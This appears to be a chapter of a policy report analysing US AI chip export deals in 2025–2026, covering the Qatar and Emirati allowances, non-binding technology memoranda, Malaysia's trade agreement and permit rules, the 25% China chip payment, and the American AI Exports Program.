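On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it would authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The Peninsula's *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI* (2026) reported that the two governments also met in Washington to sign an agreement and a memorandum of understanding on AI and critical minerals.

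The U.S. Department of Commerce disclosed much more about quantities for Qatar than it had for the Emirates in May 2025, publishing a multi-year total and its division between Qatari and American operators. If Qatar uses the whole allowance, it will receive roughly 140,000 chips a year, compared with the 500,000 that unnamed sources reported for the Emirates. Qatar's national company can have a third of the total, while G42's reported share of the Emirati total was a fifth.

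The department did not specify which chips it meant by "advanced". If QAI's 100,000 chips are at least as powerful as H100s, they alone would equal or exceed the largest national allowance Qatar could have earned under the January 2025 rule by giving suitable assurances. All buyers in Qatar without special status would have shared that allowance over three years. QAI could have asked for more by becoming a validated data center operator, but it would have had to meet published security standards.

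## Agreements with countries whose imports needed no license

Between May 2025 and November 2026, companies in Britain, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and India could buy the most capable American AI chips without a license, as long as they had no Chinese parent company and planned no prohibited use. American negotiators therefore could not offer these countries chip licenses in return for security promises. During that time, the United States signed technology or trade agreements with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Malaysia, and India joined an American-led group on AI supply chains.

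The United States still had reason to ask for help with enforcement. Its controls on reexports apply in Malaysia too, but there, as in the Emirates, it depends on local customs and police.

### The technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

Britain signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with the United States on September 18, 2025. Japan and South Korea signed theirs in late October, and the White House's *Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and Sweden* (2026) has the same form. These memoranda on science and technology cover AI alongside subjects such as quantum computing and 6G.

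The British text, the White House's *Technology Prosperity Deal*, does not mention export controls or diversion. The two governments "intend to collaborate closely" on AI infrastructure and to promote exports of chips, data centers and models. They also plan on "exploring opportunities for collaboration in building secure AI infrastructure", which they could do without securing any infrastructure. A passage on research security covers threats to universities, research organizations and industry, but not who may rent computing power from a British data center.

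The memorandum disclaims any legally binding obligation. It was also to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate US-UK trade deal. This gave the United States some leverage, but slow progress on trade would have delayed joint research while British companies kept buying chips as before. Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) notes that neither government committed to specific changes in law or policy.

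Japan's text comes closer to the subject. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) states that the governments intend to collaborate on "ensuring the rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" and to strengthen measures for critical and sensitive technologies. The memorandum does not define "protection measures". The term most likely refers to export controls, especially since the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) mentions stronger "technology protections" right after coordinated AI exports. Even so, the firmest part of the passage concerns existing rules. Japan did not agree to adopt a particular control on AI chips or to allow inspections of the places where companies use them.

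The South Korean memorandum has a similar passage. Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) quotes a White House statement that the two governments "intend to collaborate closely" on subjects including "strengthening the enforcement of technology protection measures". Like the Japanese memorandum, it is not legally binding, according to McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025). Four months after the signing, the governments agreed to set up a working group to implement it. MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026) lists AI and research security among the subjects, but not export controls.

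In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty that the other side can invoke. Governments write "intend to" when they want to record a plan without binding themselves to complete it. If Japan never strengthened any protection measures, the United States could complain or leave the memorandum, but it could not claim that Japan had broken an obligation.

That may not have worried American officials much. Britain, Japan and South Korea are allies with their own export control systems, and all three were among the 18 partners that the January 2025 rule would have let buy chips without a license. But these memoranda are poor evidence of how well negotiated assurances work, because the British and Japanese texts contain no assurances in the strict sense, and neither do the quoted parts of the Korean one.

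### Pax Silica and India

The Pax Silica declaration, which the State Department launched at a summit in Washington in December 2025, is looser still. Its signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "believe", but the text does not contain the word "shall". The declaration, attached to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers the whole AI supply chain from minerals to software.

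On export controls, the declaration's signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology. Because the policies are "respective", a country with no controls on AI chips could sign and still have none. The American commitment on access is equally weak. The signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, but the declaration doesn't define who counts as trusted. It also has no monitoring body and no procedure for dealing with a member that allows chips to be diverted.

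These undemanding terms made it easy to join. By late June 2026 the group included the European Union and at least 20 countries, counting the United States, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The EU signed on June 25, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). The Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration* has the same wording as the December text, so the declaration did not become more demanding as the group grew.

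Members have very different positions under US export law. British companies could buy freely, while Qatar and Kazakhstan are in country groups that had always needed licenses. Singapore's status as a "trusted partner" gave it no enforceable claim to access. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* names it among the countries that formed the group, but in November 2026 BIS imposed a license requirement on chips going there, citing the risk of diversion.

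India is also a member of Pax Silica, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as a reversal of the approach in the January 2025 rule, with no licensing requirement attached "yet". Carnegie also notes that American AI technology will have to compete with homegrown options as countries such as India pursue their own AI goals, and that concern is growing in the United States about India's dependence on Chinese technology. This weakens the American position, because a seller anxious to win a customer from a rival is badly placed to demand audits, particularly when the customer can already buy the product.

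### Malaysia's trade agreement

Malaysia accepted much stronger language. Its Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) with the United States, signed in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025, is mainly about tariffs but has an article on export controls. The full text is on the website of Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI).

Article 5.2 requires Malaysia, through its own regulatory process, to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies "do not backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means selling a buyer what American exporters may not. A separate paragraph sets a weaker duty for organizations on the US Entity List, requiring Malaysia to cooperate "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with them.

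The duty to align would cover AI chips, although the main text does not name them. If the United States requires a license to send an H100 from Malaysia to China, Malaysia would need a matching restriction, which its own officers could then enforce. A clause on transshipment concerns only goods that companies route through Malaysia to avoid American tariffs.

A duty to copy American controls restricts only what those controls restrict. When Malaysia signed, the United States still allowed a Malaysian data center to rent computing power to most Chinese customers, so Malaysia could have aligned fully without restricting that business. Read literally, the phrase "in force" would extend to controls that the United States adopted later, which would have committed Malaysia in advance to the remote access rule of November 2026. It is less clear whether the phrase covered the January 2025 rule, which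 was still in the regulations but was not enforced.

The Malaysian government read the article far more narrowly. MITI wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation in controlling sensitive goods and that Malaysian law governs any implementation. The ministry did not discuss the words about aligning with all American controls. The article's reference to the domestic regulatory process supports its point about Malaysian law. But a process for adopting controls is not the same as a right to decline them, and it is hard to see how "shall align with all" could mean only cooperation.

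The agreement has no court or panel to settle such a dispute. A government that believes the other has broken a provision may "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law", after seeking consultations where practicable. For the United States, that would most likely mean tariffs. The agreement does not provide for inspections of data centers or reports on chip shipments. If the United States decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may" take this into account when it administers its export controls, but is not required to.

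The table compares the five texts on the points that matter for chip security.

| Text | Legal force | Closest provision on chip security | Who checks | If a party does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK memorandum, September 2025 | Not binding | Explore collaboration on "secure AI infrastructure" | Planned ministerial group and yearly talks on general progress | No penalty; either side may leave |
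| Japan memorandum, October 2025 | Not binding | Intend to collaborate on enforcing "existing protection measures" | Nobody named | No penalty; either side may leave |
| South Korea memorandum, October 2025 | Not binding | Intend to collaborate on stronger enforcement of "technology protection measures" | Working group agreed in February 2026 | Either side may end it by written notice |
| Malaysia trade agreement, October 2025 | Written as binding, never ratified | "Shall" align with US export controls | Each government judges the other | Consultations where practicable, then action under domestic law |
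| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | No binding duties | "Understand the importance of" cooperation on enforcement | Nobody named | No provision |

### Tariffs in place of licenses

Malaysia agreed to these terms to protect its exports. MITI warned that without the agreement, Malaysian goods would face a US tariff of 24% or more, compared with 19% under the deal, and none would be exempt. The ministry also feared separate tariffs on semiconductors under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. Malaysia sold the United States 56.2 billion ringgit of semiconductors in 2024, more than a quarter of its exports there.

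The threat of tariffs is powerful but imprecise. BIS can refuse one company a license and approve another's, but a tariff imposed because a trader in Johor smuggled servers would also hurt glove makers, furniture factories and their American customers. The United States was using the same threat to obtain concessions on cars, dairy products, digital taxes and much else, so an official who wanted to punish weak chip enforcement would have had to put those concessions at risk.

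The threat also depended on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorize the broad tariffs behind the deal. The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) quotes Johari Abdul Ghani, by then Malaysia's trade minister, as saying of the deal, "It is not on hold. It is no longer there". His view may not be legally decisive. As of March 2026, neither side had given written notice of termination, and RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) describes the agreement's status as unclear.

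The distinction probably makes little practical difference to chip security. The agreement was to enter into force 60 days after both governments confirmed completing their legal procedures, or on another agreed date, but it was never ratified, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. So the only one of the five texts with a real duty on export controls apparently never took effect. This ruling did not threaten the Gulf arrangements, because the power to license chip exports does not come from the tariff powers that the court struck down.

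Tariffs can give the United States leverage over South Korea even without a treaty. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) sets out $350 billion of Korean investment alongside a 15% tariff rate and lower duties on cars. The Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026), published two weeks after the ruling, explains that the investment memorandum is not a treaty and that the threat of tariffs enforces it. The 15% rate rested on the same executive order as Malaysia's, but the car tariffs come under Section 232, which the ruling left in place. The tariff threat backs a promise to invest, however, and although the United States could in principle raise car tariffs if South Korea enforced its technology protections badly, the two governments have not publicly linked the tariffs to those protections.

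### Malaysia's permit requirement

Malaysia had adopted its own chip control three months before it signed the trade agreement. On July 14, 2025, MITI announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a Strategic Trade Permit, effective immediately. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an item will be misused must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

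Malaysian officials run this system under Malaysian law. They decide who gets a permit, and customs officers can stop a shipment that lacks one. In principle, this fills the gap in American enforcement. But it is not an assurance, because Malaysia did not promise the United States that it would keep the requirement or refuse permits for China.

The requirement's scope is less certain than the announcement suggests. Malaysia normally controls goods by putting them on its Strategic Items List, but AI chips were not on it. The ministry relied instead on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" power over unlisted goods. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, that power applies where someone knows or reasonably believes that the goods may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia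 implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) describes the directive's purpose in similar terms.

Suppose a trader in Penang wants to send 200 servers to a Chinese shopping company that will use them to recommend shoes. US law requires a license. The ministry's announcement implies that the trader also needs a Malaysian permit, but a lawyer could argue that section 12 does not cover a sale with no plausible link to weapons. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would presumably remove that doubt. The ministry was reviewing that step in July 2025, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025).

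The permit also applies only when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, so the ministry cannot use it to learn which chips have arrived, where they are installed or who rents them. The government appears to have recognized this problem. On November 12, 2026, the trade minister said Malaysia was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

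There is little evidence of how the permit has worked. The reports from late 2026 concern investigations and do not give the number of permits MITI had issued or refused. Malaysian police had been investigating American allegations of diversion since April 2025, before the permit existed. They were examining whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub and whether local proxy companies were involved, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026).

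The permit system mainly records people who apply for permits, and a smuggler would not apply. One case gives a rough idea of this limit. In AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether chips imported by Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix had later left the country. This was sixteen months after the permit requirement began, though some of the imports may predate it, and the companies may have done nothing wrong. A week later, Malaysia announced a wider review of AI chip shipments, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

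### The threat of future controls

*Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025) notes that Malaysia introduced the permit about a week after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand. The timing suggests that the prospect of a US license requirement helped prompt Malaysia's permit requirement. If so, the threat achieved more than the trade agreement did, since the permit requirement actually took effect.

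The prospect of American controls could also affect a lot of financing. On November 13, 2026, three days before BIS released its new rule, banking executives said lenders had held up about half of all financing deals for upcoming data center projects in Malaysia (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). The smuggling investigation had also unsettled the industry, so fear of new controls does not explain the whole effect. Still, a country that hopes to build a large data center industry has good reason to take the threat of controls seriously, even while its companies can buy all the chips they want.

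But a threat of this kind does not specify what the partner has to do. G42 knew it had to satisfy BIS and could discuss the requirements with American officials, while Malaysia had to guess how much enforcement would be enough to avoid restrictions. Malaysia adopted a permit requirement, signed a trade agreement and opened investigations, but the United States still imposed a license requirement in November 2026.

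Two days after BIS released the rule, Johari was asking American officials how it would affect licensing and data centers that serve third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Malaysia planned to inform all 117 approved data center projects once it had an official answer. Many of the projects' operators would now need American approval to buy chips, which gave the United States the bargaining power in Malaysia that it already had in Saudi Arabia.

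## Investment and payment terms attached to chip access

The United States asked for investment and payments as well as security promises in return for AI chips. The United Arab Emirates agreed to match its own data centers with investment in American ones, alongside a wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the US economy. The United States began considering sales of some older chips to China case by case in January 2026, and it introduced a 25% tariff that applies to those chips on their way there. China gets much less capable chips than the Emirates, but its terms are easier to look up because they are in a regulation and a presidential proclamation.

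### How the Emirati match works

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the Emirates committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The White House did not set a deadline or explain how the two governments would measure the match.

Building a data center adds computing capacity to the United States, while buying a stake in an existing one may only pay the previous owner. For example, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Delivering on Promises* (2026) lists MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, among the buyers of Aligned Data Centers, an American company valued at about $40 billion, but does not give MGX's share. The Emirates might be able to count all of Aligned's capacity toward the match, or a share of it, or only what the company builds from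 now on.

NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg story from October, describes a different measure, a dollar-for-dollar match in which the Emirates invest as much in the United States as the chips they receive are worth.

The two measures can produce very different obligations. Suppose the Emirates fill a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, the size of the planned campus's first phase. At about 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, the figure for Humain's project in Saudi Arabia, the site would hold roughly 320,000 GPUs. Under the White House wording, the Emirates would owe one gigawatt of data centers in the United States. Under the dollar-for-dollar version, they would owe an amount equal to the price of the chips, or about $13 billion at an assumed $40,000 per GPU.

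There is no good public figure for what the American gigawatt would cost, but an Emirati plan for Germany gives a rough idea. *UAE plans €40bn Germany investment, including data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Emirates intend to invest €40 billion there, including in about one gigawatt of data centers. That total is probably more than the Emirates expect to pay for the gigawatt, since it covers other investments too, but it may exclude the chips, which tenants might buy separately. If a gigawatt in the United States cost €40 billion, a $13 billion match would pay for less than a third of it. Matching all five gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would cost €200 billion at that rate, still less than a fifth of the $1.4 trillion pledge.

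Matching domestic data centers with American ones has probably not been very demanding for the Emirates so far. The approval G42 received in November 2025 covered enough chips for a data center of about 100 megawatts, which the Emirates could match with one American site of the same size. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told The National that the company would "continue to match in the US" whatever it built at home.

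The investment match affected licensing. By October 2025, BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies operating in the Emirates. A US official told Bloomberg that the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a similar amount, but would not give either figure. The Emirates apparently had to match the value of even those chips that American companies would own. The timing of further licenses was also to depend partly on Emirati investment plans.

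In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began letting G42 and other approved buyers receive chips without a license. BIS announced that the United Arab Emirates had reaffirmed its commitment to matching investments, but the regulation in the Federal Register does not require them, so G42 would not automatically lose its approval if Emirati investment fell behind.

American data centers may lack chips more than money. Eastland and King, in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, quote Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as warning that exports to the Emirates would worsen an already extreme shortage of AI chips in the United States. If he is right, an Emirati-financed data center in Texas would compete with other American buyers for the same chips.

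### The $1.4 trillion pledge

On March 21, 2025, the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025) announced the first and larger pledge, a ten-year, $1.4 trillion framework covering AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. The announcement followed a visit to Washington by Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42. The National's *US announces $1.4tn UAE tech investment framework* (2025) reported that the Emirates were expected to use the visit to press for changes to the January 2025 rule.

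What counts toward the total is not entirely clear. The White House called the pledge an investment framework, but Semafor's *UAE delivers on US investment pledge* (2026) describes a plan for "investments and procurement". If procurement counts, an Emirati airline's purchases of American aircraft could help fulfill the pledge.

Spread evenly over ten years, $1.4 trillion would be $140 billion a year. The business council counted more than $100 billion of trade and investment announced by May 2026, but that figure is a poor measure of Emirati investment in the United States. The council's list includes $65.5 billion of Boeing orders by three Emirati airlines, a $60 billion partnership to produce oil and gas in the Emirates, and $15.2 billion that Microsoft plans to invest in the Emirates. The count is also based on announcements, so some of the money may not have been spent.

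Emirati officials give a more favorable account. In June 2026, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, a senior Abu Dhabi official, reviewed a progress report with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to UAE Preferred's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026), an Emirati press release, the report showed the country well ahead of its first-year targets. In an October letter, Ambassador Al Otaiba put spending and investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars. But EconoTimes' *UAE Says $1.4 Trillion U.S. Investment Plan Is Ahead of First-Year Targets* (2026) notes that he did not disclose the targets, and that the projects in the letter did not show how he reached the total. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the Emirates met their targets, though they may have, especially if the targets start low and rise later.

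The baseline for the pledge is also uncertain. The White House put Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023, while BIS put it at "over $1 trillion" in its July 2026 rule. BIS used the same term, but its figure probably includes much of what Emirati funds hold in American markets, including small shareholdings and bonds, which direct investment normally excludes. The difference matters for judging the pledge because a fund that sells $10 billion of US government bonds to buy part of an American data center company has invested $10 billion in data centers without bringing any new money into the country.

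Other governments have made similar promises. Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). BIS's unpublished draft rule of March 2026 also included an investment condition.

### The published policy for China

The January 2026 rule for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers only chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can exchange data with its memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but the newer GB300s that G42 can buy do not.

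A seller has to meet the listed conditions to get case-by-case review. Besides independent testing, the cap on volume and the screening of remote users, the seller must certify that:

- exports to China will not delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them
- the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons uses
- customers who rent the chips will not pass on AI models trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission

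The seller must also describe the site's physical security and list intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Without the required certification, the presumption of denial still applies.

The first certification addresses McGuire's concern about supply, at least on paper. BIS's July rule for the Emirates has no equivalent requirement, so a seller could in principle send chips to G42 while American customers were still waiting for them.

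The volume cap still allows many chips. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumed that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and that American customers had bought 85% of them, or 1.7 million. On those assumptions, the cap of half that number would let China buy up to 850,000. BIS can refuse applications well before sales reach that limit.

The new policy applies only to exports from the United States. A direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial, and so does a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, even though the parent company could receive the same chips in Beijing. To use the policy, Nvidia has to bring its H200s into the United States, have a laboratory test a sample of them, and then export them to China.

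### The 25% payment

The BIS rule does not mention payments to the government, which came from a separate series of decisions. In August 2025, the administration let Nvidia and AMD sell less powerful chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not include this as a condition (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025). On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%, according to JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

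The administration then turned the 25% share into a tariff. On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips under Section 232, the national security tariff law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* describes the duty as a way to implement the 25% fee. Chips for US data centers and many other domestic uses are exempt.

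If Nvidia brought $100 million of H200s into the United States for export to China, it would owe $25 million on entry. Importers can often reclaim duties on goods they later export, but EY (2026) notes that the proclamation rules this out. The amount may differ somewhat from 25% of revenue because customs officials tax the declared import value, not the final sale price.

The proclamation does not refer to BIS's rule, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* points out that the two cover some of the same chips. CNAS assumed that BIS would approve sales only where the government could collect the money.

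*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's estimate of $6.5 billion in revenue. That would require about $26 billion in sales, or a little over $30,000 per chip if China bought all 850,000. Actual revenue depends on how many licenses BIS grants and how many chips Chinese companies buy.

The table compares the payment with the two Emirati commitments.

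| | Emirati match | $1.4 trillion pledge | Payment on chips for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Equal data center capacity, or equal to the value of the chips | $1.4 trillion, possibly including purchases | 25% of import value |
| Who receives the money | Owners and builders of US data centers | US companies and sellers of assets | US government |
| Period | None stated | Ten years | Due when chips enter the US |
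| Public terms | Brief official statements | Brief official statements | Presidential proclamation |

### Whether the government can charge for access

Critics have objected to the payment on constitutional grounds. The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* notes that in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on exports that Congress had called a "user fee", so renaming a similar charge would not necessarily make it constitutional.

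The other objection is based on the Export Control Reform Act, which gives BIS most of its authority over exports. The act bars the government from charging a fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. Several former officials cited this language against the 15% arrangement in 2025.

CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* offers a possible answer to the constitutional objection, which is that many of the chips went directly from Taiwan to foreign buyers and so were never exported from an American state. This defense is weaker under the January 2026 rule than it was for the 2025 arrangement, because chips must now enter the United States before going to China, and the second leg looks much more like an export from a state.

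The detour does let the government tax the chips as imports, though. The administration in effect argues that the 25% is a customs duty imposed under a separate law, not an export tax or a license fee. The constitutional ban on export taxes does not cover import duties, and BIS does not collect the money when it processes a license.

Lawfare argues that this separation is only formal, since a company has to pay the duty to reach the licensing system. The tariff's design supports this argument. A tariff normally raises the cost of using foreign goods at home, but this one exempts most domestic uses and gives no refund when the chips are exported, so in practice it works much like a charge on exports.

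A court could still accept the administration's account, because presidents have broad powers under Section 232. According to Lawfare, judges could at least hear a challenge to BIS's authority, even though the export control law blocks many ordinary lawsuits against the agency. The chip companies have the clearest grounds to sue, but they may prefer to pay 25% rather than risk losing the Chinese market.

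The ban on license fees is less likely to apply to the Emirati investments, because the Emirates are not paying the US government and own what they buy. The Progressive Policy Institute argued in 2025 that decisions about chip sales should rest on the best national security analysis, and that mixing in revenue was a bad mistake. This objection to the China payment also applies to the Emirati investments, which could distort those decisions in the same way.

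### The conflict-of-interest allegations

Some Emirati money has gone to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and Steve Witkoff, his Middle East envoy. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that Sheikh Tahnoon bought a half-billion-dollar stake in the company before the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 in November 2025. The business council also lists a $100 million investment in World Liberty by the Aqua1 Foundation, in a report meant to show that the Emirates were keeping their promises to the United States.

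In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs, would use World Liberty's digital currency, USD1, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The issuer of such a currency backs it with dollars or government debt, and can earn interest on them while the coins are in circulation. At an interest rate of 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. In its July 2026 rule, BIS promised MGX favorable license reviews.

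Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, said the situation "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House denied any conflict of interest, according to The Jerusalem Post, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting.

Tahnoon's roles make it reasonable to be concerned that his investment bought the approvals. He has lobbied for chip access as an Emirati official, chairs G42, the company that most needs the chips, and has invested in a business that benefits the president's family. But the order of events does not prove that the investment led to the approvals. G42 still waited six months after the May 2025 framework for its first license, and the administration had other reasons to favor the Emirates, including their help in the war with Iran and its own wish to keep Chinese suppliers out of the region.

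### Whether investment weakens the security terms

Investment can make a security violation harder to punish. Suppose American officials found that G42 had let a banned Chinese company use its chips. Cutting off G42's supply would mean lost chip sales, and it could also stop construction projects in several US states if the Emirates then held back their investments. G42 would know this, so it might take the threat of losing its chips less seriously.

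Using licenses to encourage investment also makes it harder to tell why BIS has refused or delayed one. The reason might be poor security or slow investment. An Emirati official might reasonably conclude that announcing another data center in Ohio would help more than tightening the checks on customers in Abu Dhabi.

Some evidence suggests that investment took priority over security. Bloomberg's sources said that an early American plan allowed the Emirates about 100,000 advanced chips a year, and that the number later rose to 500,000. Some US officials felt that the United States had not received enough in return, especially on China, and that the May 2025 agreement lacked detailed security conditions. In July 2026, BIS publicly secured a renewed promise of matching investment, while Just Security found no sign of new Emirati security commitments. But security still affected the administration's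 decisions, since concerns about it helped delay G42's approval and BIS attached security conditions when it granted the approval.

Supporters of the deals can reply that investment binds the Emirates more closely to the United States. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2025) presents Emirati spending on American data centers, energy and chip factories as part of a long-term strategy. A government with hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States has a lot to lose from a serious quarrel. It can't move a data center out of the country, and the US government could restrict its future investments or, in an extreme case, freeze its assets.

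This reply is more convincing for large breaches than for small ones. The United States would be very unlikely to freeze a sovereign fund's assets because one operator in Abu Dhabi had screened its customers poorly. The data center in Texas would keep earning money whether or not G42 followed its security rules. The Emirates can also invest elsewhere, as they plan to do in Germany.

The investment pledge may give the Emirates more bargaining power than it gives the United States for the next several years, because they can still withhold most of the money. Even if the business council's whole $100 billion counted toward the pledge, about 93% of the pledge would still have been outstanding in May 2026. The Emirates would have more to lose if they spent more of the promised money, which would strengthen the US position.

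Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mainly by American investors, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Just Security expects this change would give the US government greater oversight of G42's operations, though American shareholders might have little say over its data centers.

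## The American AI Exports Program

Gulf governments offered security promises and investment to get American chips. The American AI Exports Program aims instead to win customers who might otherwise buy Chinese technology. Groups of companies propose packages of American AI products, the Commerce Department selects which to promote, and American officials help sell them abroad. The department named the first 33 groups in November 2026.

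If BIS requires a license to export a chip to a particular buyer, it still requires one when the chip is part of a selected package, and it can still deny the license. The program gives American officials several new chances to ask for security terms but sets very few itself.

### From the executive order to the call for proposals

President Trump created the program on July 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14320. The order's stated goals were to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes a competing Chinese product, Alibaba and Huawei's "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and pre-trained models for buyers without much technical expertise. The American equivalent is the full-stack package, which bundles chips, data systems,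 AI models, security and applications for export.

The order required the commerce secretary to invite proposals from industry. Each proposal had to name target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, list the federal help requested, and comply with US export controls. The order also put the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, chaired by the secretary of state, in charge of coordinating government financing.

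The Commerce Department had 90 days to establish the program and announced its launch on the 90th day, October 21, 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. But it had not yet written rules for applicants, and it began by asking the public what those rules should be. Its request for information in the Federal Register drew 238 comments. The 28 questions covered basic matters, such as which countries should come first, whether each group needed a lead company and how officials should compare proposals.

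The U.S. Department of Commerce also asked whether to create a "trusted partner" program for foreign countries and companies, and what they would have to do to qualify. Foreign governments might have given assurances in return for that status. The department did not include the trusted partner program in the rules it published in April 2026. The American AI Exports Program's website, the department's *AI Consortia*, still refers to "trusted foreign buyers" without defining the term.

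The department announced its call for proposals on March 16, 2026, three days after the administration withdrew a draft worldwide licensing rule. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported delays and some confusion in the rollout. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) distinguished two kinds of company groups, which the program calls consortia. A "pre-set" consortium offers a complete package to foreign markets on a standing basis. An "on-demand" consortium forms around a particular deal and supplies only what that deal requires. The first round, from April 1 to June 30, 2026, was for pre-set consortia.

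### What a package must contain

The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The agency, which is the Commerce Department's export promotion arm, requires products or services in five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labeling data
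- AI models
- security for the models and systems
- applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming

For each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. If one manufacturer provides $60 million of servers and another $30 million of networking equipment in the same layer, the server maker must join, but the networking company can remain an ordinary supplier.

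Each consortium has one "anchor member", which submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with no foreign parent and with experience selling abroad. There is no minimum number of members, so a company that covers all five layers could apparently apply alone. A company can join several consortia.

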